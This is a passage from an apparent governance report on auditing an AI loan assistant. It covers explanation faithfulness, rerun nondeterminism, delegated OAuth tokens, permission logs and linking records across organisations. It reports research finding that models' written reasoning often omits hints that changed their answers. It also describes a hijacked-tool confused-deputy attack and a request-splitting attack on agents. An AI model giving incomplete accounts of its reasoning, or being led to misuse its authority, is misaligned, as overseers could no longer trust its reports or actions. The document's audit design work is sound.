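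The assistant's explanation is not enough to establish why it made the recommendation. Even if the recommendation had included the sentence "Refuse, because the score of 540 is below 600", that sentence would be more output from the model, and experiments have found that such explanations can leave out whatever changed the answer.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models example questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible reasons that rarely mentioned the pattern.

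Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether models that write out their reasoning before answering mention the hints that change their answers. When a hint added to a question changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily complete. Both models are now old, and their results may not hold for the model the vendor uses.

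*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports a more encouraging result. "CoT" means a model's written chain of thought. METR used hints that were too complicated for the models to exploit without working through them in writing, and the models' reasoning then almost always revealed that they had used the hint. But a model can compare 540 with 600 without writing anything down, so the trader's case is closer to the earlier experiments.

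The bank should still keep the assistant's stated reasons, because the officer may have relied on them, but should label them as the assistant's output. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stories that rationalise a result afterwards from explanations that give testable evidence. One can test the sentence about the score by changing the score and running the assistant again.

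### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Even with the same model and complete prompt, a rerun may not reproduce the original text. Some of the variation is deliberate, because models usually choose each *token* (a word or part of a word) partly at random. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which should remove the variation.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described a test in which an openly available model, Qwen3-235B, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common answer appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the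 time.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

A server processes requests from several users together as a batch. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chips add numbers, which can slightly change the result. The difference is usually too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks first, and everything after that token may change too. The wording of the trader's recommendation could therefore have depended slightly on how many other people were using the model at 10:05.

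Thinking Machines Lab also wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the faster of two versions took 42 seconds to do a job that normally took 26, about 60% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes extending this work in SGLang, a system for running language models. Different chips or software versions can still change the result. A bank that ran its own model could accept the delay, but the trader's bank would have to persuade the vendor and the model company to accept it.

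### What a rerun can still show

The bank can test whether the score mattered even if the wording varies between runs. It can run the saved application 100 times with a score of 540 and 100 times with 610, leave everything else unchanged, and count the refusals at each score. Three hypothetical results would support different conclusions.

| Refusals with 540 | Refusals with 610 | Likely conclusion |
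|---|---|---|
| 98 of 100 | 5 of 100 | The correction would probably have changed the recommendation |
| 97 of 100 | 95 of 100 | Something else in the application was enough for a refusal |
| 55 of 100 | 50 of 100 | The recommendation was close to a coin toss with either score |

The first result would be much better evidence of influence than the assistant's own explanation. It would also help the bank give the kind of explanation the Court of Justice described in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The third would embarrass the vendor, and the bank could not have discovered it from a single saved answer.

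The test has to include the vendor's later processing, because the rule about 600 might be in that code and not in the model. It must also use the saved data, because if the assistant fetches the score again, it will receive 610 in both halves of the test. Even a clear result only shows how the assistant tends to treat this application, so there is a small chance that the original run was an exception.

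### Silent model updates

A rerun is much less informative if the model has changed. A product name often refers to whatever version the model company currently offers, so the model can change while the bank's files stay the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June 2023 version. A record that named only "GPT-4" would not have distinguished the two versions.

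The ICO recommends documenting how an organisation will track each update and what changed, so that it can explain why two versions might give different outputs. For the loan, this should cover the whole assistant, because the vendor can alter its behaviour as much by rewriting the instructions or adjusting a filter as by changing the model. The assistant therefore needs its own release number that changes whenever any part does.

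The bank could ask the vendor for the following contract terms.

| Term | What the vendor would promise |
|---|---|
| Fixed version | To use a dated model version and not switch without the bank's agreement |
| Notice | To announce changes to the model, instructions, filters or settings 30 days ahead, or the same day for urgent security fixes |
| Identification | To attach the model version and the assistant's release number to every recommendation |
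| Comparison | To let the bank run a set of old applications through both versions before a switch |
| Withdrawal | To keep the old version available for reruns for as long as applicants can complain |
| Supplier terms | To obtain matching promises from the model company |

Without the last term, the others may be of little use, because the vendor can't promise to preserve a model that another company controls. That term would fit naturally in the vendor's written agreement with the model company under Article 25(4) of the AI Act. A small bank may lack the bargaining power to get all six terms, and keeping old models running for years is probably the hardest to get.

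The bank can also check for unannounced changes by sending the assistant the same invented applications every night. It should compare how often each one leads to a refusal, because the assistant's wording will vary even when nothing has changed. This would probably reveal a large change within days, but a small one might go unnoticed for months.

If the model company won't keep old versions, the bank can run a smaller comparison on the day of the decision. For every recommended refusal above €100,000, the assistant could repeat the assessment ten times with the actual score and ten times with a score just above the threshold, and save the results. For the trader's loan, this would have taken 20 extra requests and given the bank some evidence of whether the score affected the recommendation, even if the model company had withdrawn the model before the trader objected.

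## Recording what each person and system was permitted to do

A saved prompt can show that the assistant read the trader's account data, but not whether anyone had permitted it to. To establish that, an investigator needs to know who gave permission, to which software, with what limits, and whether the permission was still in force when the software used it. Many systems record only the name of the account that made the request, and the account's owner may not have been the person using it.

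### Shared passwords and service accounts

The quickest way to connect an AI agent to a company's systems is often to give it an employee's password. NIST calls this a common pattern and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability, especially in financial transactions, where nobody should be able to deny what they did. As FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* explains, a log may show that an employee's account opened a system, but not whether the employee did it, an agent did it for the employee, or the agent took an unexpected route.

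A *service account* belongs to software rather than a person, and it causes a similar problem when several programs share it. Developers often connect these programs with an API key, a long string that works like a password. According to NIST, a fixed key doesn't prove who is using it and gives broad access to the service. If the bank used one key for the assistant, two other agents and a nightly report, the log would show the same name for all four.

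| How the assistant connects | Log entry when it reads the account data | What a reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| With the officer's password | The officer read the account | Whether he or the assistant did it |
| Through a shared service account | `loan-service` read the account | Which program did it, and for whom |
| With its own identity | The assistant read the account | For whom it did so |
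| With its own identity and a recorded delegation | The assistant read the account for the officer | Whether the officer knew that it would |

NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the person or system operating it. If the agent had a separate login alone, the log would not show whom the agent was working for.

### A delegated request

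OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets software use a service with a limited, temporary token instead of someone's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), published by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues in January 2020, extends the standard to cover software that acts for someone else. It describes how to trade one token for another that names both parties.

Suppose the bank's officer asked the assistant to assess the trader's application, and at 10:02 the assistant needed a score from the bureau. The request could run as follows:

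1. The officer logs in. The bank's *authorization server*, the system that issues its tokens, provides a *subject token* that identifies him.
2. The assistant proves its own identity and receives an *actor token*.
3. The assistant sends both tokens to the authorization server and asks for a new one to use at the bureau.
4. The server checks both tokens against the bank's policy. The officer's token can include a field called `may_act`, which names the software that may act for him.
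5. The server issues a signed token that names the officer and the assistant.
6. The assistant sends this token to the bureau with its request. The bureau checks the token, returns the score of 540 and records who asked.

The new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The bank's authorization server | Who issued the token |
| `aud` | The bureau's score service | Where the assistant may use it |
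| `sub` | Officer 417 | On whose behalf the assistant is acting |
| `act` | The loan assistant | Who is acting |
| `scope` | Read credit scores | What the assistant may do |
| `exp` | 10:12 | When the token expires |

The bureau needs only the officer's staff number, not their name, as long as the bank can still match the number to a person when the trader objects.

The actor token is optional in the standard. If the assistant sends only the officer's token, the server can issue one that names the officer alone. Jones and colleagues call this *impersonation*, because the bureau can't distinguish the assistant from the officer. Even when the server receives both tokens, its policy determines whether the new one names both parties. The bank should set that policy to require both names in every token issued to an agent, or the bureau's log will contain only the officer's number.

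The opposite mistake is to name a person who delegated nothing. If the assistant started automatically when the application arrived, it should act under its own name, because a token naming the officer would be false evidence that he had asked for the score. The trader gave permission for the account data, so `sub` in the token for that data should identify the trader, not the officer.

### A chain of agents

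The assistant might pass the job of fetching data to a smaller retrieval agent. That agent exchanges the token it receives for a new one, and the server nests one `act` field inside another:

```
"sub": "officer-417",
"act": {
  "sub": "retrieval-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "loan-assistant"
  }
}
```

The outermost `act` names the current actor, here the retrieval agent. The field inside it names the assistant, which acted earlier. A longer chain would have more levels, with the first actor at the deepest.

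This history is useful to an investigator, but the bureau is not allowed to use all of it when deciding whether to release the score. Under the standard, the receiving service must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". If the bureau trusted the retrieval agent but not the assistant, it would have no basis under the standard for refusing the request. The bank's authorization server therefore has to reject unsuitable chains of actors before it issues a token.

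The earlier agents also do not sign their entries. The bureau can check that the bank's server signed the whole chain, but it must trust the bank's claim that the assistant passed on the request.

| The bureau can verify | The bureau can't establish from the token alone |
|---|---|
| The bank's server issued the token and nobody has changed it | The officer asked for a score |
| The token is for the bureau, permits reading scores and has not expired | The assistant needed this particular applicant's score |
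| The retrieval agent is the current actor | The earlier steps happened as listed |
| The sender holds the right key, if the token is bound to one | The bank has not withdrawn permission since issuing the token |

Most tokens are *bearer* tokens, which anyone who steals them can use. NIST recommends an extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which makes the sender prove that it holds a matching private key. The bank could restrict the request to one applicant by using another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, which allows much more detail than "read credit scores". The bureau could also ask the bank's server whether the token is still active, though this adds a step to every request.

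### Requests between organisations

The example assumes that the bureau accepts tokens from the bank's server. RFC 8693 doesn't establish that trust. The two organisations have to agree which keys to accept, what each permission means and how to name people and agents.

With *identity chaining*, the bureau's services don't each have to interpret the bank's tokens. The assistant asks the bank's authorization server for a signed statement addressed to the bureau's authorization server. It presents the statement to the bureau's server, which issues its own token under the bureau's rules. The bureau can grant less than the bank requested, and each organisation has a record of its own decision.

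Inside one organisation, a request may pass through several internal services. A *transaction token* is a short-lived signed token that travels with the request and carries the user's identity and the request's context, so a later service doesn't have to rely on whatever the previous one passed on. The bureau could use one to connect the arriving request to the calculation that produced 540.

The OAuth working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has developed both ideas as drafts. In August 2026, NIST still treated transaction tokens as work in development and called the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, a close relative of identity chaining, an emerging standard. Drafts can change in ways that break existing software, so the bank should check the IETF's tracker before buying and name the exact version in its contracts.

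McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing specifications also lack a consistent way to describe the actor, which forces organisations to invent their own conventions. For instance, the bureau might be unable to tell from the `act` field whether "417" is a person or a program. McGuinness proposes a common structure with a field for the type of actor. His proposal is an individual draft with no formal standing at the IETF, dated 30 April 2026 and due to expire on 1 November. For now, the bank and the bureau need to write these conventions into their own agreement.

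### What to log

A token expires within minutes, but the bank may have to explain the permission eight months later. Its software should record each decision to allow or refuse access when it makes that decision. The entry for reading the account data might look like this:

| What to record | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Request | 10:03:20, for the trader's loan application |
| Who gave permission | The trader, at 09:58 |
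| Who acted, and at whose request | The retrieval agent, for the assistant, at the officer's request |
| Permission | Read transactions on one business account |
| Limits | The past 12 months; until 10:30; at most 20 calls |
| Policy version | The bank's access policy, version 14 |
| Decision | Allowed |
| Reason | Permission in force, account matches the application, 7 calls used |
| Data returned | 214 transactions |

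If the record omits the policy version, an investigator might judge the request by the rules in force eight months later. Version 19 might prohibit retrieval agents from reading accounts, which version 14 permitted. The bank therefore has to keep the text of old policy versions as well as their numbers.

The software should log refusals too. An entry showing that the assistant requested more transactions at 10:41 and received none would help show whether it read anything after the permission ended. A lack of entries after 10:30 is evidence that it read nothing only if every route to the account data passes through the same check. The assistant could still have used a copy it saved at 10:03, which an access log would not show.

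The log should contain an identifier for each token and never the token itself. NIST warns that organisations often leave keys and tokens unprotected in logs, where anyone who finds one may be able to use it.

Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, adds that a reviewer should be able to judge the trace without replaying the task or consulting live permission systems. The trace should begin with the person who started the task and their permissions at the time, then cover each delegation, data access and combination of results. This is hard even within one company. For the loan, the bank could produce such a trace until its request reached the bureau, and would need the bureau's help after that.

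Tallam, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, also describes faults in a real business AI platform that could make a log wrong. When a gateway failed to connect a user's session to a particular workspace, it silently gave the session a wider scope. Another time, the software reported success although the connection had failed. No attacker was involved. These observations come from one platform, so they don't show how common such faults are, but they are a good reason to log the scope that the software actually applied. An entry that recorded only "allowed" would look the same whether the assistant could read one account or every account in the bank.

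### Passing on authority and combining data

Tallam argues that permissions would remain a problem even if nobody could trick an agent with malicious instructions. He identifies three problems: transitive delegation, where authority passes along a chain of agents; aggregation inference, where combined data reveal more than each part; and temporal validity, where permissions change during a task.

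The bank's officer may be able to open any business customer's file. If every agent in the chain inherited all his permissions, the retrieval agent could open those files too, although it needs only one account. But if each agent had only its own login's permissions, the retrieval agent might be unable to open that account. Permissions should therefore narrow at each step, with the officer keeping full access, the assistant limited to the trader's application, and the retrieval agent limited to reading the statements. Token exchange can express these narrower permissions, but the authorization server's policy must enforce them.

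Narrow permissions don't prevent harmful combinations of facts. Suppose the application mentions that the business closed for six weeks in spring, and the bank statements show payments to a hospital in the same weeks. The assistant may have permission to read both documents, but a summary that combines them suggests that the trader was seriously ill, which nobody gave the agency permission to learn.

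Tallam cites an attack that splits a legitimate request into parts that look harmless separately but together break the security policy. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios, which suggests that checking each part separately is inadequate. He considers the general problem unsolved, partly because nobody can specify in advance what a language model will infer from a set of documents. The bank can still record which sources contributed to each summary and prohibit particular combinations. A rule against including individual payments in anything sent to the agency would have kept the hospital out of the summary. It would not stop the model from writing "possible health problems", so someone would still need to check a sample of the summaries.

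### Withdrawing permission during a task

A token records a past decision. If the trader withdraws permission while the assistant is working, a service that checks only the token may continue to supply data until the token expires. Exchanging a token under RFC 8693 creates no close link between the old token and the new one, so withdrawing the old one does not automatically cancel the new one.

Suppose an agent makes 2 calls a second and has just received a token that lasts 10 minutes. If the trader withdraws permission immediately, the agent can still make

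$$2 \times 600 = 1{,}200$$

calls. If withdrawals are equally likely at any point in the token's life, the average is 600. A token limited to 20 calls allows at most 20 after withdrawal, whatever the agent's speed.

| Limit | Most calls after withdrawal, at 2 a second | At 20 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| 1 minute | 120 | 1,200 |
| 20 calls | 20 | 20 |
| Fresh check at every call | None, apart from a call already under way | The same |

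Tallam takes the idea of counting calls from an analysis by Parakhin, who compared tokens with the copies of data that processors keep for speed. A service needs rules to avoid honouring an outdated permission, just as a processor needs them to avoid using an outdated copy. Parakhin found a 120-fold reduction in unauthorised operations. The reduction here is 60-fold, and the ratio depends entirely on the speed, duration and limit chosen.

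At 2 calls a second, a 10-second token would also allow only 20 calls. The advantage of counting is that the limit still holds if the agent speeds up. But a slow agent could keep a 20-call token for days, so the bank should use both limits. If $v$ is the number of calls a second, $T$ the token's life in seconds and $n$ the call limit, the worst case is then

$$\min(n, vT).$$

Limiting each token to a set number of calls has its own drawbacks. An agent that works continuously at 2 calls a second would need a new 20-call token every 10 seconds, or 60 tokens in 10 minutes. If three services accept the same token and count separately, the agent can make 60 calls with it. The number of calls is also a poor measure of harm, because a single call might return a year of transactions. For the account data, where a task needs perhaps a dozen calls, a fresh check on each call seems worth the small delay.

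The bank also has to prevent tokens from outlasting the permission behind them. A 10-minute token issued at 10:25 would run until 10:35, five minutes after the trader's permission ended. At 2 calls a second, the system could make up to 600 calls without permission. The authorization server should make the token expire by 10:30.

### The trader's consent and the agency's summary

At 09:58 the trader let the bank's assistant read account data until 10:30. At 14:30 the agency's officer read a summary of an assessment that had used that data. Whether the permission covered her reading it depends partly on when the software checks the permission, and Tallam describes three possible times.

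| When the software checks | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| At the start of the task | The trader had given permission at 09:58 |
| At each access to data | The permission was still in force when the assistant read the account |
| Before delivering the result | Whether the agency's officer could receive something based on the account data |

The question would have come up only under the last check. With that check, however, the bank may do all the work and then find that it can't deliver the result. Checking at each access can also stop a task halfway, leaving the bank to decide what to do with the data it has already read. Tallam treats the choice as a governance decision that an organisation should make deliberately. The bank can combine the checks, and should do so when a decision is shared between organisations.

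The trader's permission, as worded, probably did not cover sharing the summary with the agency, mainly because it named the bank's assistant and the agency is another organisation. The time limit matters less. A limit on reading an account does not obviously limit the use of what someone has already read, or the bank would have had to decide the application by 10:30. If the summary contained only the score and the recommendation, the bank could say that it disclosed no account data, but the recommendation may still have depended on that data.

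The agency might have been entitled to the summary anyway, because data protection law provides grounds other than consent for using personal data, such as performing a public task. A permission setting in the bank's software doesn't determine whether one of those grounds applied, so an expired token doesn't prove that the use was unlawful.

The bank could have avoided much of this doubt by asking the trader for two permissions:

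- **To read:** the bank's assistant may read 12 months of transactions on this account until 10:30.
- **To use:** the bank and the guarantee agency may use the results to decide this application and to answer any complaint about it.

The software can enforce the first with a token. To enforce the second, it would have to attach the conditions to the summary and check them when the agency opened it.

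### The joint guidance on AI agents

In May 2026 six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on AI agents that supports much of the design above. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic identity and that systems refuse any agent missing from a trusted registry. Under the guidance, a central service should check identity and permission for every request. Agents should not change their own privileges, and any delegation should have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. Operators should log changes in identity and privilege and audit them regularly.

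A record of permitted actions can mislead, as one of the guidance's scenarios shows. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. Security specialists call this a *confused deputy*, a program that misuses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Recording the whole chain of delegation would give an investigator a better chance of noticing that no employee had asked for the payments.

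The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out using the assistant on the trader's €300,000 loan application, since it reads bank statements and helps to refuse the loan. The same document recommends human approval and agreement between several agents for high-stakes actions, which is not entirely consistent with that advice. The bank might argue that its assistant can only read and recommend, which reduces the risk of an unauthorised payment but doesn't protect an applicant whose statements end up in the wrong summary. The guidance isn't binding, but a bank that departs from it should record who accepted the risk and why.

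### NIST's tenets and the gaps in current standards

NIST is working on more detailed advice. In NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (February 2026), Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. They left several of this section's problems as open questions, including how to handle delegation, bind an agent to a human identity, change policies with the context and treat combined data.

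More than 600 responses helped to shape ten design tenets, which NIST published on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them together. Several match the controls in the loan example:

| What the tenets require | In the loan case |
|---|---|
| An accountable identity for each agent, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it | The assistant's own name in the bureau's log, linked to the officer |
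| Minimal, temporary and revocable access | One account, until 10:30, with a working way to withdraw permission |
| Human involvement when the stakes rise | The two officers' decisions |
| Separation of what an agent may do from what it decides to try | A policy check outside the model, which the assistant can't argue with |
| A tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter | Permission logs that the assistant has no right to edit |

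The tenets depend on each other. To stop a confused deputy, for example, an organisation needs delegation, minimal privileges, a separate policy and access decisions that always follow the same rules. NIST accepts that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and plans to work on the gaps through demonstrations and a practice guide.

Some of the gaps matter for decisions shared between organisations. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the industry still has to work out which evidence to require and when. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* says the project as first proposed left out external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may include them. The bureau receives requests from other companies' agents, and would most need the project to cover them if it had no existing agreement with those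 companies.

NIST is least confident about agents that belong to customers. A company has little control over these agents' identities and may struggle to distinguish them from people, especially if customers share their passwords with them. Work on giving such agents credentials linked to their users is at an early stage. If the trader's AI agent had logged in with the trader's password at 09:58 and clicked "allow", the bank would have recorded this as the trader's consent, and every later entry in its permission log would have relied on that record.

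## Linking records held by different organisations

Even if all five organisations record the trader's loan carefully, an investigator might be unable to combine their records. The bank probably files the case under an application number, the bureau under a customer number, the vendor under a session ID and the model company under a request ID. To join these records, the investigator needs a shared identifier, event names that mean the same thing in each record, and comparable timestamps.

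The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has struggled with the same problem in trading records. *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) quotes an earlier SEC finding that regulators can link data sources only if the sources have "key fields" in common. If those fields are missing or too coarse, someone has to link the records by hand, which delays the investigation.

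### An identifier that travels with each request

Trace Context, a web standard from W3C, is a good technical model. Software that follows it attaches a line like this to every request it sends:

```
traceparent: 00-8c1e5f0a97b24d3e6a70c4d19b52e7f3-5d2a9e714c08b6f1-01
```

The long number in the middle identifies the whole chain of requests, and the shorter one after it identifies the step that sent this request. The `00` is the format version, and the `01` means the sender may have recorded the step. Each system that passes the request on keeps the long number and replaces the shorter one with its own. Anyone who collects the entries can then work out which system called which.

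Engineers use these traces mainly to find out why software is slow or failing, so the standard needs some additions before a bank can rely on it for decisions. A trace usually covers one request, which may last a few seconds, while the trader's loan took more than four hours and involved decisions by two people. Tracing software often keeps only a sample of requests to save space. The standard also allows a gateway at the edge of a company's network to start a new trace as a defence against attacks, which would break the chain between one organisation and the next.

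The bank could therefore create a separate case identifier when the application arrives, and require everyone to keep it until the deadline for complaints has passed. Each message would carry that identifier, its own number, and the number of the message that led to it.

| Message | Case | Number | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank asks the assistant for an assessment | K-8c1e | M1 | |
| The assistant asks the bureau for a score | K-8c1e | M2 | M1 |
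| The bureau returns version 1 of the score | K-8c1e | M3 | M2 |
| The assistant returns its recommendation | K-8c1e | M4 | M1 |
| The bank sends the agency a summary | K-8c1e | M5 | M4 |
| The agency confirms the refusal | K-8c1e | M6 | M5 |

The case identifier should be random. If it contained the trader's tax number, the model company would receive that number without needing it. Even a random identifier makes it easier for two organisations that share it to compare what they know about the trader. The bank could give each organisation a different identifier and keep the table that connects them, but an investigator would then depend on the bank whenever they needed to link the organisations' records.

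A case identifier alone would not have been enough to detect the correction at 13:10, because the bureau corrected a score rather than a loan application and might have supplied the same score to three other lenders. Linking the records therefore also requires the score's version number.

### Names for events

Suppose the bank's software writes `APPROVED` when an officer accepts a recommendation, and the agency's software writes `APPROVED` when an officer grants a guarantee. If a bank officer accepted a recommendation to refuse the trader's loan, a program that merged the two logs would wrongly report that the bank had approved the loan.

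An event name is safer if it includes both the thing acted on and the act, such as `recommendation.accepted`, `loan.refused` or `score.corrected`. Each organisation can keep its own names and supply a translation table instead of rewriting its software. But somebody has to maintain those tables, and the SEC warns that translating data sources into one format is complex and prone to error. A vague name such as `score.updated` would be especially unhelpful here, because it could mean either that the trader had just paid off a debt or that the earlier score was wrong.

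### A clock that runs 90 seconds fast

If the vendor's clock was 90 seconds fast, the vendor's log has the 10:05:10 recommendation at 10:06:40, after the officer's approval at 10:06:00. When the merged record is sorted by time, the approval appears 40 seconds before the recommendation, and the trader's lawyer would reasonably ask what the officer had approved.

Entries for sending and receiving can correct the order. In this invented version, both organisations log to a tenth of a second and the bank's clock is correct.

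| Event | Whose clock | Logged time |
|---|---|---|
| The bank sends its request | Bank | 10:01:40.0 |
| The vendor receives the request | Vendor | 10:03:10.4 |
| The vendor sends the recommendation | Vendor | 10:06:40.0 |
| The bank receives the recommendation | Bank | 10:05:10.6 |
| The officer approves it | Bank | 10:06:00.0 |

The bank can't have received the recommendation before the vendor sent it, and the bank's clock recorded the receipt 49.4 seconds before the approval. An investigator can therefore establish that the recommendation came before the approval without knowing which clock was wrong. Leslie Lamport set out this reasoning in 1978 in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*. Events within one system have an order, and sending a message always comes before receiving it. Investigators can chain these two facts across any number of systems.

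The same entries also show roughly how wrong the vendor's clock was. Call the four times of sending and receiving $t_1$ to $t_4$, in the order of the table, and let $\theta$ be the number of seconds by which the vendor's clock is ahead. Neither message can have taken less than no time to arrive, so

$$t_3 - t_4 \le \theta \le t_2 - t_1$$

which here gives a value between 89.4 and 90.4 seconds. If the two messages took equally long, the answer is the midpoint, 89.9. Computers that set their clocks over the internet use much the same calculation. The recommendation therefore left the vendor between 10:05:09.6 and 10:05:10.6 by the bank's clock. An investigator should add the corrected time next to the logged one and leave the original entry alone.

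This assumes nobody reset the vendor's clock between 10:01 and 10:05. A second exchange of messages, such as the assistant's request for account data, would help check this.

Messages can't be used to establish the order of events in organisations that didn't communicate. If the bureau sent no notice of its correction, only the clock times can be used to work out whether the correction came before the agency's confirmation. When each clock may be wrong by up to $e$ seconds in either direction, two events need to be recorded more than $2e$ seconds apart for their order to be certain. The correction came 80 minutes before the confirmation, so the order is certain unless a clock was wrong by at least 40 minutes. If the correction had come only 30 seconds before, a clock that was 90 seconds out could have reversed the recorded order and changed the conclusion about whether the agency's officer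 could have known of the correction.

A bad clock can also make a permitted action look like a violation. If the assistant read the trader's account at 10:29:00, the vendor's log would put it at 10:30:30, half a minute after the permission ended. A time zone error can be just as misleading, so every timestamp should include its offset from UTC.

### Signed pointers

The bureau may be willing to confirm that it corrected the score but not to give the agency its calculation. Ojewale and colleagues suggest signed pointers for such cases. The organisation that holds a record signs and publishes the address of its log, the log number and the event number. It can add a few harmless details, such as version identifiers, hashes of the underlying files and general statements about what they contain.

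For the correction at 13:10, the pointer might contain the event name `score.corrected`, the identifiers of versions 1 and 2, the time, and a hash of the full record. The agency's software could use this to detect that version 1 was out of date without receiving either score. Eight months later, an investigator entitled to see the full record could request it from the bureau and check it against the hash.

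If the bureau has deleted the record, the pointer still proves that the bureau once claimed to have it. The bureau also chooses what to publish, so if it never published a pointer for the correction, nobody outside would have reason to ask for the record.

### Matching both sides of an exchange

The sender and the recipient should both log each message between organisations. If the recipient also returns a signed receipt, an entry missing from one log can be detected from the other. The table shows what an investigator could conclude about the bureau's notice to the bank.

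| The bureau's log | The bank's log | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Notice sent, receipt from the bank | Notice received | The bank got the notice, so the next question is what it did with it |
| Notice sent, receipt from the bank | No entry | The bank got the notice and then lost or deleted its entry |
| Notice sent, no receipt | No entry | The notice got lost, or the bank's system failed before recording it |
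| No entry | Notice received, signed by the bureau | The bureau's log is incomplete |
| No entry | No entry | The bureau sent nothing, or both entries are missing |

The last row is the weak point, because matching won't expose two organisations that both choose to delete their records of a message. Numbering the messages helps a little with accidental losses. If the bureau numbers its notices to the bank, and the bank has 211 and 213, its staff can ask for 212 the same day. Numbering doesn't help if the missing notice was the latest one, so the bureau should also send a count every evening, even when it is zero.

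When an event stays inside one organisation, no other organisation has a record to match against it. For example, only the agency could have recorded what its officer had on her screen at 14:30.

### Four ways to arrange the records

The organisations also have to decide where to keep the records. They could keep separate logs and hand them over on request, or sign and log every message at both ends. They could all report to a central repository, or run a shared ledger, with a copy held by each member, that no member can change alone.

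| Design | Cost | Confidentiality | Single point of failure | Ability to detect gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate logs, shared on request | Low until there is a dispute, then high | Strong, since each organisation decides what to release | None, but each organisation can lose its own part | Poor, because a missing entry looks as if nothing happened |
| Signed logs at both ends | Moderate: keys, a common message format, daily matching | Good, since each organisation sees only its own exchanges | Shared services, such as those that issue certificates | Good for messages, poor for events inside one organisation |
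| Central repository | High, and the members must agree who pays | Weak, since one operator holds everything | The repository and its operator | Good, if everyone has to report |
| Jointly run ledger | High: every member runs or pays for a copy | Depends on whether members enter full records or only pointers | No single computer, but faulty shared software can affect everyone | Good for entries that refer to each other, poor for anything never entered |

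Ojewale and colleagues mention a variant in which a neutral party runs the ledger and records which organisation wrote each entry. This is cheaper than running a copy at every member, but it reintroduces a single point of failure, the neutral party.

Of the ways to link records across organisations, the shared ledger has had the fewest successes. TradeLens, a blockchain platform that the shipping company Maersk and IBM launched in 2018, let carriers, ports and customs offices share records about containers. In November 2022 they announced that they would close it because it had not gained the industry-wide cooperation it needed. The technology worked well enough, but too few of Maersk's competitors wanted to keep their records on a platform that Maersk partly owned. A bank and a public agency don't compete in this way, but their vendors do.

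### Signed logs at both ends: Estonia's X-Road

Estonia has used the second design since 2001. Its government agencies and many companies exchange data over X-Road, which has no central data store. Each member connects through a *security server*, which signs outgoing messages, checks the signatures on incoming ones and logs both. A trusted service timestamps the logged messages, usually in batches. If the population register answers a query from the tax office, both have a signed record of the query and the answer.

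X-Road already provides most of what is needed to link the records in the loan case. Each request has a unique identifier, and the response includes a hash of the request, so nobody can later attach the response to a different request. One field identifies the user who made the request. Another, called `issue`, can hold the number of the application or document that gave rise to it, and so can serve as the case identifier described above. But `issue` is optional, and if the bank left it blank, an investigator would have signed proof that the bureau supplied a score but no direct link to the trader's application.

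Each member also keeps its own log, so an investigator has to ask all of them for their parts. Members can choose to log a message without its body, which protects privacy but leaves only evidence that some exchange took place. The signature is the organisation's, so proving which official made the request depends on the organisation's own login records. X-Road does not record events behind the security servers, including what an official did with the answer.

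Members exchange messages directly, so there is no central computer whose failure would immediately stop them all. But they depend on shared services for certificates, timestamps and the list of members. If timestamping fails for longer than a set period, a security server stops accepting messages because it could no longer prove when they were sent. This is a sensible choice for evidence, but if a bank adopted it, a fault in the timestamping service could hold up its loans.

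### A central repository: the US Consolidated Audit Trail

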